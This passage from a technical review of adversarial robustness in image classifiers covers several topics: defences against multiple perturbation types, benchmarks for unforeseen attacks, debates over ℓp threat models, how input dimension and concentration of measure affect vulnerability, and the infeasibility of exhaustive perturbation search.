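Training against both types therefore lowered accuracy by five to eight points, but it worked much better than training against only one. A CIFAR-10 network trained only against ℓ∞ changes kept 16.4% accuracy when the attacker could also use ℓ1 changes, and 8.7% when she could also rotate or shift the picture. The conflict is much milder on real pictures than in the theorem.

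Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes helped the attacker little. It can't help at all against a linear classifier, because the damage from each type is proportional to its share of the budget. The damage a mixture does is therefore an average of the two, which is never more than the larger one. This argument doesn't apply to rotations, because a rotation isn't a small sum of changes to pixels, and mixing rotations with pixel changes reduced accuracy on MNIST by another 21 points. A network that resists each type separately may still fail when the attacker combines them.

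Results were much worse when Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations together. The best accuracy under attack was only about 50%, although networks trained against a single type resisted that type well. The cause was partly gradient masking. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are black, with a value of 0, and the networks learnt to ignore values below about 0.3, which was the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ∞ attacker can't raise a black pixel above that threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can, but the gradient is zero until the pixel crosses it, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

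The networks therefore resisted the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training, but attacks that don't use gradients showed that they were still vulnerable to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. This casts doubt on the view that adversarial training is safe from gradient masking as long as the training attack is strong. Networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone seemed to become actually robust to that type.

### Transfer between perturbation types

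Defenders can't train against every possible change, so it matters whether robustness to one type carries over to others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested this on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with five types of perturbation: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, changes to the coefficients that JPEG compression uses, and elastic deformation. An elastic deformation moves each pixel a short distance, with neighbouring pixels moving in similar directions, like stretching a picture printed on rubber.

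They trained networks against each of five perturbation types at several budgets, then attacked every network with 32 combinations of type and budget. Training against large elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against the other four types. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks were slightly less robust to ℓ∞ attacks than networks trained against ℓ∞, but more robust to all the other types.

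The range of budgets tested can create or hide such effects. If an evaluator tests one type only at harmless budgets and another only at severe ones, the second will look more dangerous. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately choosing unequal ranges that made ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did in the full results. They recommend that each range start where a network trained against the attack loses almost no accuracy, and end where it loses a lot or where the images confuse people. They weren't confident that their elastic attack found the worst deformations even with 100 steps, so the accuracy they report under that attack may be too high.

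### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

The same group turned the idea into a benchmark. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the defender may train against ℓ∞, ℓ2 or other changes, but not against the six types in the test. The six are ℓ1, elastic and JPEG changes, artificial fog, artificial snow, and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. The attacker optimises the fog or snow instead of drawing it at random. Snowflakes became fainter during optimisation but fooled the network more often than heavy random snow.

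Accuracies under different attacks aren't directly comparable, because some attacks are harder to resist. For each attack, the benchmark therefore computes

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six budgets) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training against that attack)

A score of 100 means the model does as well as networks trained against that attack. The table gives the results for ℓ∞ training at increasing budgets, measured in brightness steps out of 255.

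| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score against the six unforeseen types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some ℓ∞ training improved average robustness across all these types. But when the budget rose from 4 to 16, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points while the average score for unforeseen types fell by almost five. An evaluator who tested only ℓ∞ would have chosen the model that was less robust to the unforeseen types on average. Falling clean accuracy may explain part of the drop in the unforeseen score.

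ℓ2 training reached 50.7 on the unforeseen types, the best result for a single training type in these comparisons. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice as much computation and raised the score only to 50.9. A method called AugMix, which mixes random alterations of the training pictures and uses no adversarial examples, raised an ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and also increased its clean accuracy slightly. That is still less than half the score from ℓ2 training.

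A larger team later rebuilt the benchmark. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in a later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which dates from 2023, supply nineteen attacks and use eight of them for the main score. Each one applies an effect A to a picture x and optimises the settings of that effect:

altered picture = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In this formula δ controls the attack's effect, such as the pattern of rings that the "wood" attack lays over the picture, rather than changing the pixels directly. PGD can search for the worst settings as usual, because the effect is differentiable. The main score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks, this time on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

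| Model | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Lowest of the eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |

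ConvNeXt-V2-large had no measured robustness to ℓ∞ changes but a higher average than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that ℓp robustness isn't necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks. But ConvNeXt-V2-large is a bigger, newer network trained on more data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. It also failed completely against the JPEG attack, despite its higher average. An attacker who could choose among the eight attacks would leave each model with at most the accuracy in the last column.

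### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, describe both problems, known types and unforeseen ones, as a single game. First, the environment fixes a set K of attacks that the model will face and a set of attacks that the defender knows about. The defender then trains a model using only the attacks in the second set. She wins if

(the model's error against K) / (the lowest error any model could have against K) ≤ γ

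where γ is a threshold fixed in advance. If the two sets are the same, the defender has full knowledge, as in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments. If they only overlap, she has partial knowledge. Dividing by the lowest possible error means that the defender doesn't lose merely because the task is impossible.

The benchmark covers nine attack types on CIFAR-10, each at 20 strengths. Besides ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they include colour shifts, two ways of moving pixels, two kinds of JPEG change, and changes limited by a neural network's estimate of visual similarity. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against all 180 attacks. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy against an attack, so they scored each model's accuracy as a percentage of that achieved by a small network (ResNet-18) trained against exactly that attack.

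The best average score was 67.76, for a model trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. The best score on a model's worst attack was only 3.30, so every model had an accuracy of at most 3.3% against at least one attack, while guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. No model averaged above 38.48 across the strengths of elastic deformation.

In a separate experiment on networks trained against the visual-similarity attack, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst one because of elastic deformation. Larger networks also did worse than smaller ones in that experiment, whereas earlier work on single ℓp types had found that size helped.

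A worst-case score near zero doesn't show that any of the 16 models fails within its own threat model. The model with the best average score was trained on only about 9% of the attacks, and the 20 attack strengths include budgets larger than those its designers had trained for.

### Does an attack outside the threat model count?

Carlini and colleagues would not call such a result a break, but they think it may show that a system has limited practical value.

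Gilmer and colleagues object to the threat models themselves. They counted more than fifty papers in which the attacker starts with a randomly chosen picture and can add a perturbation of limited ℓp size. Many of these papers cited security as motivation. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example.

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for example, must get past software that recognises the broadcast. The stream has to be watchable but doesn't have to look like the original, so pirates crop the video or film a television screen. Spammers who send pictures design them from scratch, so there is no original to measure a perturbation from. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

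Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, so that a person could still read every digit, and accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six queries to find an error. Any ℓp budget large enough to include the background changes would also include pictures of other digits, so further progress on ℓp robustness was unlikely to help against such changes.

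In their simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on clean pictures. In the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, ℓ∞ training with a budget of 16 steps raised the error on clean pictures from 13.3% to 25.5%. An attacker who picks clean pictures at random would then need about four attempts on average, instead of between seven and eight.

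Carlini and colleagues accept that ℓp limits don't match real threats, but expect a model that fails within them to fail under realistic attacks too. A year earlier, Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers originally chose ℓp limits as a toy problem, hoping its solutions would carry over to other settings. But the best solutions train directly against the ℓp attack and don't seem to carry over. Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing defences on kinds of change that the designers didn't use in training, as the benchmarks above do.

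The results from Kaufmann and colleagues partly support both sides. ConvNeXt-V2-large failed completely under ℓ∞ attacks and also did badly on the unforeseen attacks, as Carlini and colleagues would expect. But its ℓ∞ accuracy did not predict how it compared with the ResNet-50 models on those unforeseen attacks, which a designer choosing between models needs to know.

Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so the dispute isn't simply between two camps. In the paper with Gilmer, he dissents from his co-authors' argument about clean errors. He argues that the number of errors a model makes on random pictures matters less to an attacker than whether she can find errors easily and repeat them. He also considers small perturbations worth studying as basic research, even without a direct use in security.

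Goodfellow suggests choosing a defence based on an estimate of how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on clean pictures by five points and raises accuracy under attack by 45 points. It is worth using if more than 10% of inputs come from attackers, because at 10% the expected loss and gain are equal (0.9 × 5 = 0.1 × 45). For one defence by Kannan and colleagues, this threshold was 7.1%, based on a ten-step attack. The threshold depends on the strength of the attack. If a stronger attack reduced the gain in the example from 45 points to five, the defence would be worth using only if attackers supplied more than half of all inputs.

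## Why more input dimensions make small perturbations stronger

Whichever perturbation type an evaluator chooses, ordinary pictures tend to lie very close to inputs that an ordinary network gets wrong. An attacker changes each value only slightly, but can make all the changes push the network's output in the same direction. Their effects add up across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture or the 150,528 in a 224×224 photograph.

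### Many small changes to a linear score

Suppose a classifier computes a linear score w · x from an input with d values. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the largest possible change is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

In a linear model, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts each of the d input values by ε in the direction that moves the score towards the wrong answer. If the weights have an average absolute value of m, the score changes by εmd, so doubling the number of input values doubles the effect. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this argument in 2014. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because most of the changes it makes to the score cancel out.

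*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) corrected one part of the argument by taking into account that weights get smaller as the input grows. Engineers normally start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, d, so that signals don't fade or explode from layer to layer. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the attack changes the score by ε × d × 1/√d, or ε√d.

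The table shows the effect for weights of exactly this size with random signs, input values of typical size 1, and a budget of 0.03.

| Input values | Typical score | Typical change from random noise | Change from the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,072 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| 150,528 | 1 | 0.03 | 11.6 |

In both cases, noise barely changes the score, but the attack can usually reverse its sign. The attack has about seven times as much effect with the larger input.

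### The same growth in deep networks

A small enough ℓ∞ attack on a deep network raises the loss by about ε‖∇L‖₁, the attack's budget times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, at the start of training, this norm grows as √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Their proof covers a wide class of fully connected and convolutional networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged, but not residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip layers. The effect of an ℓ2 attack grows at the same rate if its budget increases with √d, which keeps the typical change per input value the same.

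An untrained network classifies no better than chance, so the theorem matters only if the gradient norm still grows with input dimension after training. To test this, researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels across by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the gradient norm still grew in proportion to √d, which made the networks with larger inputs more vulnerable. Accuracy on clean pictures was the same at every size.

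Adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence on input size. Strong enough training eliminated this dependence, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. This fits the linear argument, because training on small adversarial perturbations has nearly the same effect as penalising large gradients.

The attacks in this experiment could change each value by only 0.08% of its range, a fifth of one brightness step. A linear approximation works best for such small changes, so the result may not hold at the usual budget of eight steps. The gradients also remained much larger on test pictures than on training pictures, and this gap grew in proportion to √d.

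Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, found a less regular pattern. They resized pictures from three collections by interpolation and trained ordinary networks on them. Under most attacks, robustness first rose with picture size and then fell, but the initial rise did not appear under Carlini and Wagner's attack. They suspected that the rise occurred because networks trained on very small pictures had overfitted, since those networks were also less accurate on clean pictures.

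### Concentration of measure

The linear argument depends on how networks work. Another argument uses only the geometry of the input space and applies to any classifier.

All possible pictures with d values between 0 and 1 form a cube in d dimensions. Imagine a classifier that adds up all the values and answers "bright" if the sum is more than d/2 and "dark" otherwise. The ℓ2 distance from a picture to this boundary is

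|sum of the values − d/2| / √d

If the values are random, their sum has a standard deviation of √(d/12), so the typical distance to the boundary is √(1/12), or about 0.29, in any dimension. Two random pictures are about √(d/6) apart, which is 23 for CIFAR-10 and 158 for 224×224 pictures. The distance to the boundary therefore shrinks relative to the distance between pictures as the dimension grows.

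In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set that fills at least half the space, whatever the set's shape. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues used it to prove a limit on the robustness of every classifier.

Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. Everything the classifier labels differently then fills at least half, so nearly every point is within a short distance ε of that region. The remaining "safe" points have a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Let U be the highest density of the class's pictures, where 1 is the density of pictures spread evenly over the whole cube. The probability that a picture from the class is safe is then at most U times the safe volume. So a random picture from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial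 example within an ℓ2 distance of ε with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, which would make the bound stronger. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) identify this as a typo and give the form above, which follows from the original proof.

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 0.993 in any dimension, but a perturbation of the same length becomes harder to see as the input grows. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over all the values changes each by 4.6 brightness steps in a CIFAR-10 picture and by 0.7 in a 224×224 picture.

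U = 1 is an extreme case because the class fills the whole cube evenly, so a classifier that assigns it at most half the cube mislabels at least half of the class's pictures without any attack. A fairer example has two classes that each fill a different half of the cube, which a classifier can separate perfectly. Then U = 2, and the bound at ε = 1 is still 0.986.

The geometric argument is much weaker under ℓ∞. Suppose a classifier checks only whether one input value exceeds 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change its answer for only about 6% of random inputs, however many other values each input has. Shafahi and colleagues show that their ℓ∞ bound can't be improved much, because some sets nearly reach it. Concentration of measure alone therefore can't explain why ordinary networks fail completely at the usual ℓ∞ budget.

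### Real pictures fill very little of the cube

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, unlike those in random inputs, which look like television static. If all the pictures in a class lie in a region that occupies a fraction V of the cube, their density must reach at least 1/V somewhere, so U must be at least 1/V. If V is tiny, U is so large that the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out.

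Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated this fraction for real classes. They used PCA to line up a box with the directions in which the pictures of a class vary, made it just large enough to hold them all, and wrote its volume as

V = exp(−λd)

For a collection of vegetable-seed photographs, the average λ was 0.80 at 32×32 pixels, which gives a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. At 96×96, λ rose to 2.91, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially with dimension. At λ = 0.80, the bound becomes useful only when the typical change per value is about half the full brightness range, far more than any meaningful budget allows.

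The exact volumes are uncertain. The calculation needed at least 30,000 pictures per class, so the team rotated, cropped and filtered each original to make dozens of altered copies. The team treats these copies as a numerical aid and doesn't claim that they represent the class faithfully. But the volumes are so small that even large errors would not change the conclusion about the bound.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in an exponentially small volume. Small volumes alone aren't enough, since two classes might occupy the same small region. If the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, because it can give the same label to every point within ε of a class's region.

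Their example uses the surface of a sphere of radius 1. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 from a pole, with its density rising without limit towards the pole, and the other spreads evenly over the rest. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of the second class lies near the equator, about 1.57 from the pole. A classifier could draw its boundary at a distance of 0.5 from the pole, which would be at least 0.4 from any point in the first class and typically about 1.07 from points in the second. U is infinite for the first class, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound for spheres gives no information about it.

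Pal and colleagues prove that such classifiers exist but give no general way to find them. The estimates of λ also don't show that photographs meet the second condition, that classes lie far apart. For the seed pictures at 96×96, λ was 2.31 for the whole collection and 2.91 for an average class, so much of the concentration comes from properties that all the pictures share.

### The same pictures at different resolutions

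The theory doesn't settle what happens with real pictures, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured it. They shrank the same high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels across, because comparing MNIST with ImageNet changes what the pictures show as well as the number of pixels. Their three collections contained 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food (Food-30), and 17,411 AI-generated images that a classifier had to match to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB).

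At each resolution, they trained four kinds of network, each in versions with adversarial training, with JPEG compression, with a denoising step and with no defence, for a total of 192 networks. They attacked every network with PGD, tuned to find small perturbations, and recorded the mean squared change per input value needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. They then compared the most robust network at each resolution.

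The table converts their results into typical changes per value (root mean square, in brightness steps out of 255) and total ℓ2 lengths.

| Collection | Typical change, 64×64 | Typical change, 400×400 | Fall in mean squared change | ℓ2 length, 64×64 | ℓ2 length, 400×400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 15 times | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6 times | 2.0 | 5.2 |
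| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.5 | 22 times | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Attacks on larger pictures therefore needed much smaller changes to each value. But the perturbation's total (ℓ2) length increased, so larger pictures were easier to attack only as measured by the change per value. That measure is usually more relevant to visibility, but an evaluator who kept the ℓ2 budget fixed would have found these networks more robust at higher resolution.

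A 400×400 picture has 39 times as many values as a 64×64 one. If the necessary perturbation had kept the same ℓ2 length, as the cube bound suggests for a fixed U, the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39. The √d argument predicts the same fall. The measured falls were by factors of 6 to 22, so vulnerability grew with resolution, but more slowly than either argument predicts.

Like the results of any attack, these figures are upper bounds. At 400×400, the most robust network for ResynthDB used JPEG compression, which can hide gradients, so its true figure may be even lower. However, networks trained on the larger pictures were usually more accurate on clean pictures and could remain so under very small perturbations.

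### The extra cost of choosing the wrong label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the geometric argument to targeted attacks. The region for one particular wrong label may fill much less than half the cube, so the attacker may have to go further to reach it. If every class fills at least a fraction V₀ of the cube, they prove that the extra ℓ2 distance is at most about

√( ln(1/V₀) / π )

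For 15 classes of equal size this is 0.93, whatever the dimension. In a larger picture, the attacker can spread this extra distance over more values, so the extra change to each value shrinks towards zero.

Their measurements partly agree. Averaged over targets, targeted attacks on VegSeed needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at 64×64 and 2.3 times at 400×400. For the hardest target, the ratio fell from 6.3 to 3.2. The average ratio also fell on Food-30, from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 at 64×64 to 2.3 at 128×128, then rose to 3.9 at 400×400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute that rise to numerical errors in measuring very small perturbations.

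These results aren't strong evidence for the geometric explanation. The theorem assumes that U stays bounded as the dimension grows, but the same study found that it doesn't. On Food-30, the extra ℓ2 length for a targeted attack grew from about 1.7 to 3.2. The extra length per value fell only because there were so many more values.

### Whether dimension or the network is to blame

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real pictures, the way neural networks work, or some combination of these.

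An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that dimension alone doesn't make networks easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, and ordinary networks were much easier to fool on the larger digits. But a classifier could average each block back to a single pixel and then classify the digit as before. To have the same effect on that classifier, a perturbation would need b times the ℓ2 length, which is the same typical change per pixel. The researchers proved that the best achievable robustness also grows by a factor of b, so the ordinary networks' extra vulnerability came from how they were trained. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool a network roughly doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts.

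Shafahi and colleagues also compared two datasets of almost equal dimension, digits enlarged to 56×56 (3,136 values) and CIFAR-10 (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels. In terms of the bound, the explanation is that CIFAR-10 classes are more spread out and have a lower U. However, this compares only two datasets, and nobody knows the true U of either.

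Simon-Gabriel and colleagues blame the classifier. They argue that more detail should make a picture easier to recognise, so a network that becomes more fragile at higher resolution is using the detail badly. They tested this on about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 broad classes. With PGD training, networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the original 256×256 pictures than on shrunken versions, although vulnerability still tended to grow with dimension.

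That result seems to conflict with the 2026 study, in which even the most robust networks became easier to fool at higher resolution. Different training methods may explain part of the conflict. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried PGD training at many strengths, and on the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures the dependence on dimension disappeared only at high strengths. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe only one training method, in which each attack stopped as soon as it caused a mistake. Their networks therefore learnt from perturbations just large enough to fool them, and stronger training might have reduced the effect of resolution.

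*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* cites proofs that adversarial examples exist in trained two-layer networks. Unlike the cube bound, these proofs are about the networks that training produces, so they don't imply that a robust classifier is impossible.

### The set of inputs that a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues propose that the dimension that matters is that of a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, rather than that of the input or the data. This manifold is the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. If the "cat" manifold spreads through most of the input space, a picture of a dog is likely to be close to it.

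To sample the set, they start with a picture of uniform random noise and follow the gradient to increase the probability of "cat". After each step they clip the values to the range from 0 to 1, and they stop when the probability exceeds 0.9. They then apply PCA to the samples and measure how many directions they vary in, using a quantity called the participation ratio:

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

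If the samples vary equally in three directions, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 98, 1 and 1, the ratio is 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10, and another estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. An ordinary ImageNet network had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, had a ratio above 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters.

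To connect dimension with distance, they modelled the set as an ellipsoid with k dimensions, placed at random in a space with d dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(d − k)/6 + ( max(0, √(k/6) − R) )²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term measures how far the point lies from the ellipsoid in the directions the ellipsoid doesn't cover, and the second how far it lies outside the ellipsoid in the other directions. With d = 3,072, the first term is 509 for k = 20 but only 2 for k = 3,060.

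They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional sets, and tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with published AutoAttack results. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and the distance from random noise to the set grew. Even the most robust networks had ratios of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratio was as low as 80 for deer, and some samples from its lowest-dimensional classes looked like real animals. Samples from high-dimensional sets looked like noise. A smaller comparison of ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

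### What the measured dimension can support

Salvatore and colleagues reason that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, and conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially more inputs to each class than people do. But the participation ratio doesn't measure volume. A cube with sides of 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions has the maximum ratio, 3,072, yet fills only one part in 10³⁰⁷² of the input space, a cube with sides of 1. No input can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the sets of inputs that a network confidently assigns to each of the ten classes don't overlap, and they can't each fill most of the space.

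The distance formula has the same limitation, because its second term depends on the size of the ellipsoid. Salvatore and colleagues report that, when the radii are chosen to match the estimated volume of the ordinary network's set, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 allows a perturbation of length at most 1.74. The model therefore shows that a high-dimensional set can be closer, but not that it is close enough for an attack to succeed.

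The sampling method may also inflate the ratio. A million images of uniform noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's. The search starts from such noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. In a fragile network this happens after a very small change, so the samples may mostly reflect the starting noise. In a robust network the search has to change the noise much more, which could lower the ratio. If so, the sampling method produces part of the correlation with robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements starting from real photographs and got similar results, which supports their claim about distance but doesn't fix this problem with the dimension estimates.

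The comparison with people is also uneven, because the network's set includes every input it confidently calls a cat, while the human figure comes only from photographs in a collection. A person would still recognise those cats with a little noise added to every pixel, so the full set of pictures that people call cats must also extend in all 3,072 directions, although not very far in most of them.

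None of this rules out the proposed cause. Ordinary networks confidently label noise as objects, and the more robust networks in the study did so less readily. But nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to have lower-dimensional sets. Adversarial training might make a network robust in some other way and reduce the measured dimension as a side effect. A direct test would reduce the dimension on purpose and then attack the resulting network.

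## Why the perturbation space cannot be searched in full

Trying every permitted perturbation would remove any doubt that a defence had survived only because the attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues point out that worst-case robustness could in theory be computed this way, but they see the amount of computation required in practice as the main reason defences are hard to evaluate.

### Counting the permitted pictures

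Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 leaves a value up to 17 settings, its own and eight on either side. The number of permitted versions of a CIFAR-10 picture, with its 3,072 values, is therefore up to

17³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁰

Values close to 0 or 255 have fewer settings, but even a completely black picture has 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, permitted versions. A computer testing a billion billion versions per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶ of them. An evaluator might try only the extremes, moving every value up or down by the full eight steps, as the fast gradient sign method does. That still leaves 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, combinations.

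There are so many possible perturbations because the attacker controls many settings. A rotation combined with a shift has only three settings, an angle and two distances. With the 61 whole-degree angles from −30° to 30° and whole-pixel shifts of up to three pixels each way, there are 61 × 49 = 2,989 versions to test, although this misses angles between whole degrees. Carlini and colleagues suggest attacks of this kind partly because an evaluator can run them by brute force, so masked gradients can't interfere.

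### How rarely a random direction helps

An evaluator who can't test every perturbation could test a random sample. Suppose the decision boundary near a picture is flat, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it has length D. Any other perturbation moves the picture toward the boundary by its own length times the cosine of the angle between it and the shortest one. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A perturbation of length 10D therefore needs a cosine of at least 0.1 to reach the boundary.

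In d dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least t with a given direction is at most

exp(−dt²/2)

For d = 3,072 and t = 0.1, this chance is about 2 in 10 million. It falls very quickly as the attacker's allowance gets smaller or the picture gets larger.

| Length allowed, as a multiple of the shortest | Cosine needed | Bound on the chance, 3,072 values | Bound on the chance, 150,528 values |
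| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2% | 2 × 10⁻⁸² |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻³²⁷ |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹³⁰⁸ |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸¹⁷² |

Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.17 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about a third of the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If the decision boundary were flat and 0.17 away, a random perturbation of size 0.5 would have at most about a 10⁻⁷⁷ chance of crossing it.

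Carlini and colleagues still recommend random search as a sanity check, with a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred inputs. Among 300,000 random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the one closest to the direction of the shortest adversarial perturbation will typically have a cosine of about 0.08 with it. If the decision boundary is roughly flat, a perturbation in that random direction must be about 12 times as long as the shortest one to succeed. A random search that finds nothing is therefore very weak evidence that the defence is robust. But if it finds an adversarial example that the main attack missed, the main attack has a fault.

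### Between random noise and the worst case

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an attacker who is given m random directions and looks for the shortest successful perturbation among their combinations. When m = 1, she can choose only how far to move along one random line, while m = d, the dimension of the input, lets her choose any perturbation.

A random set of m directions captures, on average, a share m/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. The best available cosine is therefore about √(m/d), and the shortest successful perturbation has a length of about

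√(d/m) × D

The table applies this to CIFAR-10, using Carlini and Wagner's figure of 0.17 for D.

| Directions available | Multiple of the shortest perturbation | ℓ2 length | Typical change per value, in brightness steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 3,072 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| 307 (10%) | 3.2 | 0.54 | 2.5 |
| 31 (1%) | 10 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 55 | 9.4 | 43 |

A little guidance helps an attacker far more than a lot of random sampling. Random noise has to change a typical pixel value by 43 brightness steps to fool the classifier, which anyone would notice. An attacker who can choose among combinations of 31 random directions needs to change it by fewer than eight.

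Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four ordinary networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, drawing new random directions for each of 1,000 pictures. An attacker limited to 1% of the directions needed perturbations that were, on average, 4% to 10% longer than the formula predicts. They didn't report averages for a single random direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extends the theory to several kinds of random noise and reports that it accurately predicted how deep networks respond.

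The formula assumes a nearly flat boundary, which is a stricter assumption as d grows. A random perturbation 55 times as long as D moves the picture almost parallel to the boundary. Over a distance s in that direction, a spherical boundary of radius R bends by about s²/(2R), which here is dD²/(2R). To keep this below a tenth of D, the radius must be at least 5d times D, or about 15,000 times the distance from the picture to the boundary. The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues sets a condition at least this strict.

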